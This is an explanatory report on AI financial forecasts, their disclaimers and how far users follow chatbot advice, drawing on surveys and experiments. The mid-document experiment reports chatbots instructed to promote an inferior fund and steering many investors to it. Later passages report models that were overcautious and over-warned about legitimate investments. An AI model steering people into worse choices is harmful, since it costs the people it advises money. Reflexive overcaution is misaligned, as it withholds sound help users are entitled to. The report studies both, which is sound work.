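# Do disclaimers on AI-generated financial predictions change user behaviour?

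## AI market forecasts, their disclaimers and the people who use them

An AI market forecast is a statement by an AI system about a future price, a future return or the best investment to make. Examples include a chatbot's guess at next month's share price, a list of shares to buy and a suggested portfolio, since a sensible portfolio recommendation depends on some view of how its parts will perform. Some forecasts come from tools that investment firms built to make them. Many come from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which were not built or authorised specifically to give financial advice. Forecasts often come with a disclaimer, a statement that limits what the reader should take from the forecast or what the provider is responsible for.

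Providers may add a disclaimer to keep users from staking money on a bad forecast, or to shift the legal risk of a bad forecast onto the person who followed it. A disclaimer may do the second without changing what users do. Few researchers have run experiments on disclaimers for AI market forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as investment advertisements, warning labels and AI advice on subjects other than money, and some of it applies to market forecasts better than the rest.

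### One forecast and the notices around it

In an invented example, a user with £5,000 in savings asks a general-purpose chatbot which share to buy for the next three months. The answer opens with "This is information, not financial advice." It then forecasts that shares in a certain battery maker, now at £8, will probably reach £9 to £10 by the end of March. It suggests investing £3,000 now and £2,000 more if the price dips, and selling the whole holding if the price drops to £7. It ends with a reminder that investments can fall as well as rise. Small grey print beneath the text box reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

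Real conversations are similar. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to people while they chat, includes a logged exchange in which a chatbot recommended a short-term share trade and asked the participant how much to invest and for how long. It then proposed an allocation, an entry strategy, profit targets, an expected return and a stop-loss (a price at which to sell to limit losses).

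The invented answer contains four kinds of caution. The grey line is an error notice, a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. The opening sentence is a not-advice statement, which describes the output as information rather than financial advice. The reminder about falling investments is a risk warning, which states that losses are possible or that past returns don't predict future ones. The word "probably" and the range of £9 to £10 are hedges, which express doubt within the forecast itself through words, a range or a probability.

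A hedge can help readers tell the chatbot's best forecasts from its worst, provided that the range it gives widens when the outcome is harder to predict. The error notice, the not-advice statement and the risk warning cannot do this because they are boilerplate, wording that stays the same whatever the forecast says. All three could have appeared unchanged if the chatbot had picked a supermarket or a government bond.

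Statements that an AI's answer is not advice vary in how much they explain. Freya, a customer tool from the US investment company Fidelity, answers personal finance questions and, as Fortune (2026) reported, makes very clear that its responses are not advice. A model's answer in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) also gives reasons: the model has no information about the user's income, debts, risk tolerance or tax status, its training data stops at a certain date, and it has no live prices. Readers can act on these reasons, for example by looking up today's price.

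The "not advice" label may also be wrong. Li, Williams and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock write in *Between the Lines* (2026) that investment advice under US rules typically involves a personalised call to buy, sell or hold specific securities, fitted to the recipient's finances, risk tolerance and goals. They point out that a conversation can begin with a question about what an exchange-traded fund is and drift through follow-up questions into personal guidance, without any single message that would trigger a filter. A disclaimer at the top stays the same as the conversation changes. In the invented case, it appears directly above an amount, an entry plan and an exit price for one person's savings.

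### What a disclaimer is for, and how often one appears

A disclaimer may be meant to inform readers, change their decisions or limit the provider's liability. It informs readers if they know something afterwards that they did not know before, which researchers can test by asking them. It changes decisions if people who see it invest differently from comparable people who do not. Whether it limits liability depends on courts and regulators, and it might help a provider in a dispute even if it never changed anyone's purchase. Much confusion comes from treating evidence that a disclaimer achieved one of these aims as evidence that it achieved another, as when a company infers that a warning protected users because they remember it.

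Disclaimers can serve these purposes only if they appear. The closest evidence on how often chatbots attach them to financial answers comes from medicine. *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an analysis of language models' answers to medical questions. The researchers counted a disclaimer when the model explicitly wrote that it was not a licensed medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for professional advice. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

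In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health cases to 41 models and found an AI or medical disclaimer in 11% of the 35,055 answers, a higher rate than in the earlier analysis. The rate varied widely between models. The two studies cover different subjects and define disclaimers differently, so the higher figure does not show that disclaimers are coming back. Many more answers, 85%, advised seeing a professional, which gives the reader a next step without qualifying the answer itself.

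These researchers sent their questions straight to the models through a programming interface, so their count leaves out any fixed line that a chatbot's website prints below the conversation. A user may therefore see a warning about errors on every visit even when the answers contain no disclaimer. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such answer in full, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote for a 26-year-old who wanted to know how much to spend and where to put savings as interest rates fell. It recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing of perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and low-cost index funds. It doesn't warn that it may contain errors or state that it isn't financial advice, and it mentions risk only in remarking that a short-term bond fund may fluctuate modestly. However, Choukhmane and colleagues had asked for 200 words or fewer, and a model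 may well drop the disclaimer first to meet a word limit.

### Relying on a forecast

Reliance is the degree to which a forecast changes what the user decides. Someone who had already decided to buy shares in a battery maker before asking the chatbot has not relied on its forecast, even though the purchase matches it. Researchers have several formulas for measuring reliance.

Over-reliance means following a wrong or unsound recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a sound one. Appropriate reliance means following sound recommendations and rejecting unsound ones. The soundness of a market forecast should be judged by what anyone could have known at the time. Because a careful forecast can lose money and a foolish one can make money, one quarter's result is weak evidence of whether the user was right to follow the forecast.

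Relying less on AI forecasts does not necessarily leave users better off. If a disclaimer makes users 20% less likely to follow any forecast, good or bad, some will avoid buying a bad share, but others will skip a worthwhile pension contribution. Whether users gain overall depends on how many of the forecasts were bad.

Doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it are also separate, and a disclaimer may affect one without affecting the others. A user can doubt the battery forecast and still buy the shares because they are willing to gamble £5,000. Another can check it by asking a second chatbot that draws on the same news stories. The participant in *Safety Nudges* challenged the chatbot when it assigned exact probabilities to possible equipment faults, and the chatbot acknowledged that nobody had measured them. But when offered a share trade with an expected return, the same participant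 asked for more guidance. This is only one person, but it shows that someone who questions a chatbot's figures about equipment may not question its figures about investments.

### Who uses these tools and what they believe

The best figures on users come from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator that has asked AI providers for disclaimers, has two recent surveys. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 adults with a bank account in April 2026. Of these, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, and 61% of that group had it suggest what they should do. Among people who had shopped for investments in the previous year, about a third had used AI. In the United States, Choukhmane and colleagues found that 48% of their respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months. They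 recruited through an online survey platform, which probably attracts people comfortable with such tools.

The FCA ran the other survey on 24 July 2026, with 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% of them trusted AI tools, compared with 47% who trusted television and radio, 46% the press and 29% social media influencers. In the broader April sample, only 26% thought tools like ChatGPT were a reliable source of financial information or advice. The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions and partly because of age, since reliability ratings in April were much lower among older people.

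Many of the young investors were mistaken about how they were protected. About 44% believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information. And 32% expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, either from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed financial firms, or through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and customers. The mistake about regulation is understandable, because a tool that a company sets up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit, while a general-purpose chatbot does not, yet both can produce much the same paragraph about the same fund.

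Yonder asked what people could do if something went wrong after a general-purpose chatbot had advised them on investments. The correct answer was that no formal route existed. The wrong answers were that people had a right to have the firm consider a complaint fairly, and that they could go to the ombudsman.

| | All consumers | AI users | Users of AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that there is no formal route | 40% | 43% | 39% |
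| Name at least one route that does not exist | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who already use AI for their finances are about as likely as everyone else to know the truth, but fewer are unsure and more are confidently wrong. The survey can't establish whether using AI leads to the false belief or the reverse. The belief may be linked to trust in AI's candour. Among regular users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 39% thought they had a route to complain, compared with 18% of regular users who lacked that trust.

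The July answers also show how little awareness of error need imply. Of the young investors, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% saw the need to check the sources it refers to. Yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on AI output. If all three figures cover the whole sample, at least 11% knew that AI can be wrong and still thought its output enough to decide on, because 73% and 38% together overshoot 100% by that much. By the same arithmetic at least 24% combined the belief in checking with the belief that AI alone will do. (They may have meant that one follows up the chatbot's references and then takes its word.)

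An error notice gives three in four of these investors no new information. A statement that the output is not financial advice does not correct the mistake about compensation, since a reader can accept it and still expect the ombudsman to step in. A warning that no compensation scheme covers users' losses would at least be new to many of them, whether or not it changed their decisions.

The evidence on what people do after receiving AI advice is all self-reported. Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 62–80% told Yonder/FCA that they had compared its advice with other information, and 14–25% that they had followed its suggestion, depending on the product. Respondents could give more than one answer, and some may have said they compared because it sounds responsible. In NerdWallet's survey of Americans, 20% of those who had followed a chatbot's money advice said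 they did so right away, with no follow-up questions, further research or human input. They make up much less than 20% of all users.

### How good the forecasts are

Relying on a forecast harms users only if it leads them to worse decisions than they would otherwise have made. The case for discouraging reliance therefore depends on how forecasts compare with the market and with users' own habits, and these two comparisons give different results.

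The most direct test of AI share picking comes from the Spanish securities regulator. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score all 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. Each month they built a portfolio that bought the five top-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest, and compared its return with the index's. They tested three approaches: a simple question of the kind a casual investor might type, a structured prompt that prescribed financial measures and weights, and the same structured prompt with a person reviewing the answers and having the model correct its errors. The t-statistic in the table is the average return divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more is conventionally taken as a sign of more than luck.

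| How the models were used | Monthly return above the index | Average t-statistic | Correct calls on beating the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0.18 | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 2.16 | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 2.45 | 57.1% |

The user in the invented case belongs in the top row. A return of 0.35% a month would come to about 4% a year, which is well worth having, but a ten-month trial is too short to distinguish it from chance. The impressive result in the bottom row required someone who could notice when a model had treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as bad news or retrieved the accounts of a German firm with a similar name. Models improved during the trial and have improved since, but a better model does not guarantee a better return, because prices tend to adjust to forecasts that any trader can get for a few pounds.

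Factual errors make up a small share of the claims in AI-generated investment memos, but they add up because each memo makes many claims. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports a check of 77,272 claims in research memos by four AI agents, with 360 memos per agent. Depending on the agent, 37–47% of claims passed in full, and the checks refuted 1.2–1.8%. Since each memo contains about fifty claims, this works out at an average of 0.6 to 1.1 refuted claims per memo, most of them wrong numbers.

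The claim that AI gets 57% of financial answers wrong, which circulated in September 2026, comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, so it has an interest in the result. It put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. Randall (2026) explains in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were omissions, while invented rules made up 6.1%. The best model passed 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The questions covered topics such as pensions, inheritance tax, mortgages and debt, so the 57% is not an error rate for market forecasts. However, wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones, which matters for forecasts too because readers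 get no hedging to signal an error.

The results differ when people ask how to divide their savings over a lifetime. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice, passed the usable ones to GPT-5.2, and simulated people following the answers every year from age 22, with random pay changes, job losses and market returns. They compared the results with what the respondents said they did, and with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how much to save and how much risk to take at each age. Following the advice moved most people closer to the theory. Nearly everyone came to own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and virtually all had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents of every age had little saved. The advice also had faults, including needlessly sharp spending cuts after a job loss and a failure to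 rebalance portfolios. Newer and rival models gave similar results. Because nobody follows a chatbot's advice so strictly for decades, the simulation measures the quality of the advice but does not show what people do with it.

Compared with professionals, the chatbots look weaker because they are too cautious, a fault that risk warnings don't guard against. King's Business School reports that nine models and 190 financial advisers assessed the same ten fictional clients. Most models proposed safer portfolios than the advisers did, but this did little to reduce long-term volatility. Over 20 years, that caution could cost someone who invested £100,000 as much as £42,000 in lost returns, although the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that seven models switched from warning to endorsement in only 0.27% of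 cases when eager investors pressed them, but that some were also too cautious and over-warned about legitimate investments.

Advice also varies between users. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* tested seven chatbots on cases that differed only in the person's race and gender, and three recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 suggested a lower share of diversified equities when an otherwise identical request was labelled as coming from a woman, but they found no such effect for race.

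A general-purpose chatbot thus attaches the same grey disclaimer to three-month share picks that nobody has shown to be worth following when a casual user asks for them, and to long-term savings plans that would improve on what many households do now. Whether the disclaimer helps depends on what the user would otherwise do with the money. If it stops a user with £5,000 from making the battery trade and they buy an index fund instead, it does some good. But if the chatbot suggested the index fund, and an equally effective disclaimer leads the user to keep the money in a current account for ten years, the user ends up poorer on average.

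## Measuring how far people follow an AI recommendation

Unlike a survey, an experiment can record what people choose and compare it with the choices of similar people who had no advice. The difference between the two groups shows how much influence a disclaimer has to counter. Researchers measure this influence in several ways, and the same behaviour can look like heavy reliance on one measure and light reliance on another.

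### Weight of advice, agreement and pass-through

Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user expects a share to rise by 2% over the next year, a chatbot forecasts a rise of 10%, and the user settles on 6%. The user has moved 4 of the 8 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A user who ignores the forecast scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. Moving away from the forecast gives a negative score, and overshooting to 12% gives 1.25.

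An average of 0.5 can mean that every user moved halfway to the forecast, or that half adopted it fully and the other half ignored it. In the second case, only half of them needed a warning. The measure can also exaggerate small changes when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 9%, sees a forecast of 10% and ends at 11% scores 2, although they moved only half as far as the user who went from 2% to 6%.

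Weight of advice cannot be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, avoided the measure partly for this reason when they studied bank customers deciding whether to fund loans. They point out that advice may convince people that a first choice they were unsure about was right, which the measure does not count as taking advice. For example, a user who already expected a 10% rise might double their stake after a chatbot forecast the same figure, and weight of advice would not reflect that change.

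For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often the final choice agrees with the recommendation, but this count includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. The same problem arose in the experiment behind the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), in which Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed income and cash after seeing a sound or an unsound suggestion. The unsound suggestion put 20% in cash, which is very high, but participants tended towards that much cash whichever suggestion they saw, so they seemed to follow the bad advice more closely than the good. About three months later, the Commission collected a second wave of data, with the same cash share in both suggestions and a control group that received no suggestion.

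Comparing each person's choices before and after the advice removes some of this coincidence, but people also change their minds because they get a second look. To measure pass-through, which avoids this problem, researchers randomly give people one of two recommendations, then divide the difference between the groups' average final choices by the difference between the recommendations. Suppose a chatbot tells half its users to expect a 10% rise and the other half a 2% fall, a gap of 12 points. If the first group ends up expecting a 6% rise on average and the second a 2% rise, the pass-through is 4/12, or about 0.33. Any general tendency to grow cautious on a second look affects both groups and cancels out.

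Anything else the two recommendations have in common also cancels out. If talking to a chatbot makes people trade more often whatever it recommends, pass-through will not capture that effect. To measure it, researchers need a group that gets no advice.

### When less reliance helps

Whether a general fall in reliance helps users depends on how many of the recommendations are sound. If 60 of 100 recommendations are sound and users follow 70% of both the sound and the unsound ones, they follow 42 sound recommendations and reject 12 unsound ones, making 54 good decisions. If a disclaimer cuts both rates to 60%, users reject 16 unsound recommendations but follow only 36 sound ones, so the total falls to 52. If only 40 of the 100 were sound, the same cut would raise the total from 46 to 48.

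| Sound recommendations | Share that users follow | Sound and followed | Unsound and rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% of both kinds | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| 60 | 60% of both kinds | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| 60 | 70% of sound, 50% of unsound | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| 40 | 70% of both kinds | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| 40 | 60% of both kinds | 24 | 24 | 48 |

If a share *s* of the recommendations is sound and users follow sound and unsound ones at the same rate *f*, the share of good decisions is *sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*). A disclaimer that lowers *f* equally for both kinds raises this share when *s* is below one half and lowers it when *s* is above one half. The effect is small when *s* is close to one half.

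In the middle row of the table, appropriate reliance improves. Users still follow 70% of the sound recommendations but only 50% of the unsound ones, and they make 62 good decisions. No uniform change could achieve this, since users who followed every recommendation would make only 60. Boilerplate can be expected, at most, to shift both rates together.

The count gives every decision equal weight, but decisions are seldom equally important. Suppose following an unsound recommendation loses three times as much money as following a sound one earns. A disclaimer that makes people follow both kinds less, by the same proportion, then leaves users better off as long as fewer than 75% of the recommendations are sound. This may be the case for tips on single shares. With advice to start a pension, ignoring sound advice is more likely to be the expensive mistake, and the threshold then falls below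 50%.

### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how far a chatbot can move investors, though its participants chose between two funds and the choice involved no price forecast. By design, one fund was better whatever the market did. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They saw the exact fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index, only after making this decision. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

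For someone investing *x* units a period, the fees leave (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with B, and market growth multiplies both by the same amount. At 45 units, A leaves 39.1 and B leaves 37.8. At 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. The two are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is always better below that amount and B above it. Greubel and colleagues could therefore mark each recommendation right or wrong immediately. With a real share tip, anyone would have to wait for prices to move and guess how much risk a person wanted to take.

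Three hundred investors chose without advice. Six hundred consulted a neutrally presented chatbot, 600 consulted a chatbot presented as their bank's, and 600 messaged another participant playing a financial adviser. Another 200 dealt with people who said they worked as financial advisers. Within each group with an adviser or chatbot, a random draw decided which provider the adviser or chatbot would promote.

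The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Greubel and colleagues gave them the investor's chosen amount and both sets of fees, and told them which provider to promote, but supplied no arguments or persuasion tactics. Investors were not told about this instruction. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so any bad advice almost always came from the instruction rather than from a failure to work out the fees.

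Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so after advice.

| Source of advice | Advice promoted the better fund | Advice promoted the worse fund | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

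The 87% overstates the chatbot's influence, because most of those investors would have chosen the better fund anyway. If the neutral chatbot put nobody off the fund it promoted, it persuaded about two-thirds of the investors who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund, and misled a little under half of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one.

Investors using the bank's chatbot were told that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. That participant did earn £2.50 whenever the investor chose the promoted fund. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make investors warier, but it made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. Given the standard error of 4.0 points, the disclosure could have led up to about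 9 more investors in 100 to choose the better fund, which is not enough to undo most of a 29-point effect.

However, investors did not learn how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they could not tell in which direction to correct for it. Naming the fund that paid the bank might have worked better. The experiment also provides little evidence about the usual disclaimers on AI answers, which warn about errors and so give users a reason to doubt the adviser's competence rather than its motives.

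Being able to choose well without advice gave people little protection against a bad recommendation. Among people who invested enough to make B the better provider, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A. These people were more financially literate on average. Greubel and colleagues suggest that they may have followed the familiar rule of picking the lowest management fee, which happened to be right in their case. People who rely on such a rule may not know how to respond when a chatbot brings up the other fee.

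Only 28% of the people who invested less chose correctly without advice. The neutral chatbot raised this to 74% when it promoted the right provider. A warning that put this group off sound advice would do them considerable harm.

These effects came from short conversations. Investors most often sent one message, and few sent more than three. To find out why the chatbots outdid the human advisers, Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate every transcript for persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without telling it who had given the advice. AI advice averaged 6.2 and human advice 4.7. Adjusting for the rating shrank the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when they also adjusted for language style. A model may prefer text that resembles its own, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from a different company, gave similar results.

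Investors' satisfaction was only a weak indicator of bad advice. Those the neutral chatbot steered towards the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 among those it steered towards the better one.

The main reason for caution is that the stakes were tiny. At the index's average rate of growth, choosing the wrong provider cost participants about 6p if they invested everything. With £5,000 of their own savings, people might resist the recommendation more, or they might rely on the chatbot even more because the decision frightened them.

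These results also allow a more realistic version of the calculation about good decisions. With the neutral chatbot's figures, investors would choose equally well with or without its advice if it promoted the better fund about 55% of the time. At 99%, the model's accuracy when nobody told it which side to take, about 87% of investors would choose well. A disclaimer that made everyone ignore such a chatbot would lead to about 23 fewer good decisions in every 100. If somebody had rigged the chatbot to always promote the worse fund, the same disclaimer would lead to 29 more good decisions in every 100.

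### Pension savers who go part of the way

People dividing a pension among several products can follow advice partly, whereas a choice between two funds forces them to accept or reject it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who are responsible for choosing the investments in their workplace pensions and bear the risk. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI recommendation beside their own figures and could revise their allocation. Their bonus, between 500 and 30,000 won, depended on a simulation of retirement wealth, so both return and risk affected it.

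Half the participants saw a cautious portfolio from GPT-4o, and the other half saw a bold one from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% of the money in a single very high-risk product. Participants knew that an AI system had made the recommendation, but not which model. Both models used the same table of past returns. Choi and colleagues ran each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for the bold portfolio and 16 times for the cautious one. A saver who asked either model once would therefore usually have received a different portfolio from the one participants saw.

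The pass-through was 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). The bold recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the cautious one did, and people who saw it held 13.7 points more in those products than people who saw the cautious one. Their expected annual return was 1.2 points higher, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary, was 2.1 points higher. The recommendation the researchers happened to give participants therefore affected how much risk they took, but it did not detectably change their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation.

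Choi and colleagues also calculated a weight of advice. Because each portfolio involved eleven products rather than a single number, they drew a line from each person's first portfolio to the recommended one and measured how far along that line the revision went. For example, someone might start with everything in savings, get a chatbot recommendation of 50% savings and 50% shares, and end with 60% savings, 20% shares and 20% bonds.

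| | Savings | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that the chatbot recommends | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Change that the person makes | −40 | +20 | +20 |

Multiplying the two rows column by column and adding the results gives 2,000 + 1,000 + 0 = 3,000. The bonds add 0 because they were the person's own idea. Doing the same with the recommended change and itself gives 5,000, so the weight of advice is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6.

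In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among those who revised, and 0.41 among all participants when those who changed nothing are counted as zero. This differs from the pass-through of 0.37 because weight of advice divides each person's move by that person's own distance from the recommendation, whereas pass-through compares the two groups along the line that joins the two recommendations. Changes that the AI had not suggested made up almost half of the average revision, measured by squared length.

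A short paragraph explaining the recommendation made no reliable difference. The pass-through was 0.41 with the explanation and 0.32 without, a gap that chance could easily produce. The notes to the product table include a warning that past returns do not guarantee future ones. If participants saw these notes, they followed the recommendation to this extent with a risk warning on the screen. But all of them would have seen the warning, so we cannot tell whether they would have followed the recommendation more closely without it.

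Some of those who held back were overconfident. Afterwards, 27% of participants said that their own first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for 3%. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have formed the belief after deciding, to justify their choice. Either way, a low weight of advice is poor evidence that someone has judged the advice carefully.

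### Whether people trust AI less than a person

Chatbots had an advantage over human advisers in the two-fund choice, but other experiments don't find one. Choi and colleagues note that research on algorithms in general has found evidence of both algorithm aversion, where people rely less on an algorithm than on a human even when the algorithm performs better, and the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Investors can find a bare forecast for a share index less credible once they learn that AI produced it, even though it still changes their expectations.

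The Ontario Securities Commission found no discernible difference in how closely people followed suggestions from an AI tool and from a human. People followed a human using an AI tool most closely, with allocations that deviated from the suggestion 9% less than in the human group and 6% less than in the AI group, but these differences were not statistically significant. Unsound suggestions materially affected how people divided a hypothetical $20,000, whatever the source. Because the money was hypothetical, participants had little reason to look for flaws in the suggestions.

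Yang and colleagues did find that people were reluctant to follow AI advice. In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with a large German savings bank to recruit customers visiting two of its branches, 130 of whom are included in the analysis. Each customer considered ten real personal loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Customers had €100 to invest in each loan and decided whether to invest it once before receiving advice and again afterwards. The researchers paid some customers, chosen by lottery, according to one of their decisions.

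The advice included a recommendation to invest or not and a grade for the risk of default. Some customers were told that it came from an AI model, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with the AI. For each loan, the banker's advice was the answer that bankers at the two branches had given most often after seeing the AI's risk grade. On the four loans where both versions of the advice were identical, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time when they were told it came from the AI and 79% when they were told it came from the banker. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences among recommendations and among customers, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and not statistically significant for safer ones.

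Another group received the banker's advice without hearing about the AI, and followed it about as often as customers who knew about the AI. This suggests that customers valued the banker rather than the combination of banker and AI. In an online follow-up, Yang and colleagues gave 100 people identical advice and told them all that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the advice more when a banker was involved. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to emotional trust, since they found no evidence that people expected the banker's advice to be more accurate.

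Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, so following the advice paid off, and customers who were wary of the AI mostly relied on it too little. The researchers warn that customers could lose by trusting a banker in the same way when the AI behind the advice is unreliable.

An experiment on Nvidia's share price comes closest to how people ordinarily use a chatbot for market forecasts. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises the results, which appeared in Harvard Business Review. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then discussed the forecast in small groups, while the rest consulted ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

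The managers who had used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who had talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. Çelebi lists several proposed explanations, including that ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future and that its detailed, confident answers impressed people.

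The finding on accuracy is weaker than a sample of 300 would suggest, because every forecast was for the same share on the same date. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The shift in expectations is better evidence because it does not depend on the later price. But the experiment had no group whose members reconsidered their forecasts alone, so the $7.31 difference between the two shifts combines the effect of ChatGPT with the effect of colleagues. The difference also does not give a weight of advice, which would require the price that ChatGPT suggested to each manager. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, which many current chatbots can look up.

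### Why the results differ

How people respond to advice probably depends a great deal on what they can see of it. The savings-bank customers saw a verdict, a risk grade and a description of the source, and could not ask the adviser why, so they had to judge the advice largely by who gave it. The investors choosing between two funds could read an argument about fees and ask questions, and in that experiment presenting the chatbot as the bank's made no detectable difference. The Korean result fits this explanation less well, since adding reasons to the recommendation had no reliable effect. However, those reasons were a fixed paragraph, which could not answer a user's particular doubts as a chatbot can.

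The human advisers were also very different. The savings-bank customers were visiting a branch when they learned that a banker had contributed to the advice. Those who believed that a banker alone had advised them were told that the banker drew on experience and would gain if they invested well. Greubel and colleagues used strangers on the internet, and told investors that these strangers would earn a bonus depending on their choice. People could easily follow an AI less than the banker but more than the stranger, even if their attitude to AI was the same in both cases.

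Pass-through varies partly because of the choices on offer. The difference column in the table of fund choices measures pass-through, because the two recommendations are exact opposites and each investor picks one fund or the other. Pass-through was 53–55% for the chatbots in that table, compared with 37% for the Korean pension savers, who had eleven products to choose from and no obviously right answer. The savers had also entered their own portfolio before they saw the AI recommendation, and people may be more reluctant to give up an answer they have already committed to. Most chatbot users ask before they have worked out an answer, so experiments that require a first estimate may understate how far people follow a chatbot in ordinary use.

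The experiments were also run years apart, with the bank customers in 2021, the Korean savers in spring 2024 and the fund investors in spring 2026. Over that period, AI models quickly became better at arguing a case, and many people got used to asking them for advice. The experiments differ in too many other ways to separate the effect of time from the effect of design, but wariness measured in 2021 is a poor guide to how users behave now.

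For disclaimers, the most important of these explanations is whether the AI gives only a verdict or also argues for it. People may judge an AI's advice by its source only when they have little else to judge it by. If so, an error notice, which draws attention to the source, should have the most effect beside a bare price target and the least beside a long answer that gives reasons and responds to objections. None of these experiments added or removed an error notice, so they don't test this prediction.

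## Choosing the wording: what tests of investment disclaimers found

Researchers were testing the wording of investment disclaimers long before people could ask chatbots for investment tips. Most of these tests used advertisements for mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy a portfolio of shares or bonds. In the United States, such advertisements warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results". None of the experiments in this section involved an AI market forecast. But like an AI forecast with a disclaimer, a fund advertisement shows investors an attractive number, with a sentence meant to stop them from relying on it too much.

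### Why fund advertisements warn about past performance

Fund companies tend to advertise funds that have recently done well. *Mutual Fund Advertising* (2011), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, cites a study in which advertised funds had returned about 26% over the previous year, compared with about 6% for similar funds without advertisements. A year after the advertisements appeared, the advertised funds were doing no better than various benchmarks. They still attracted about 20% more new money than similar funds. Some companies also start several funds privately and market only the ones that do well, though with enough funds, a few will have an excellent record by luck alone.

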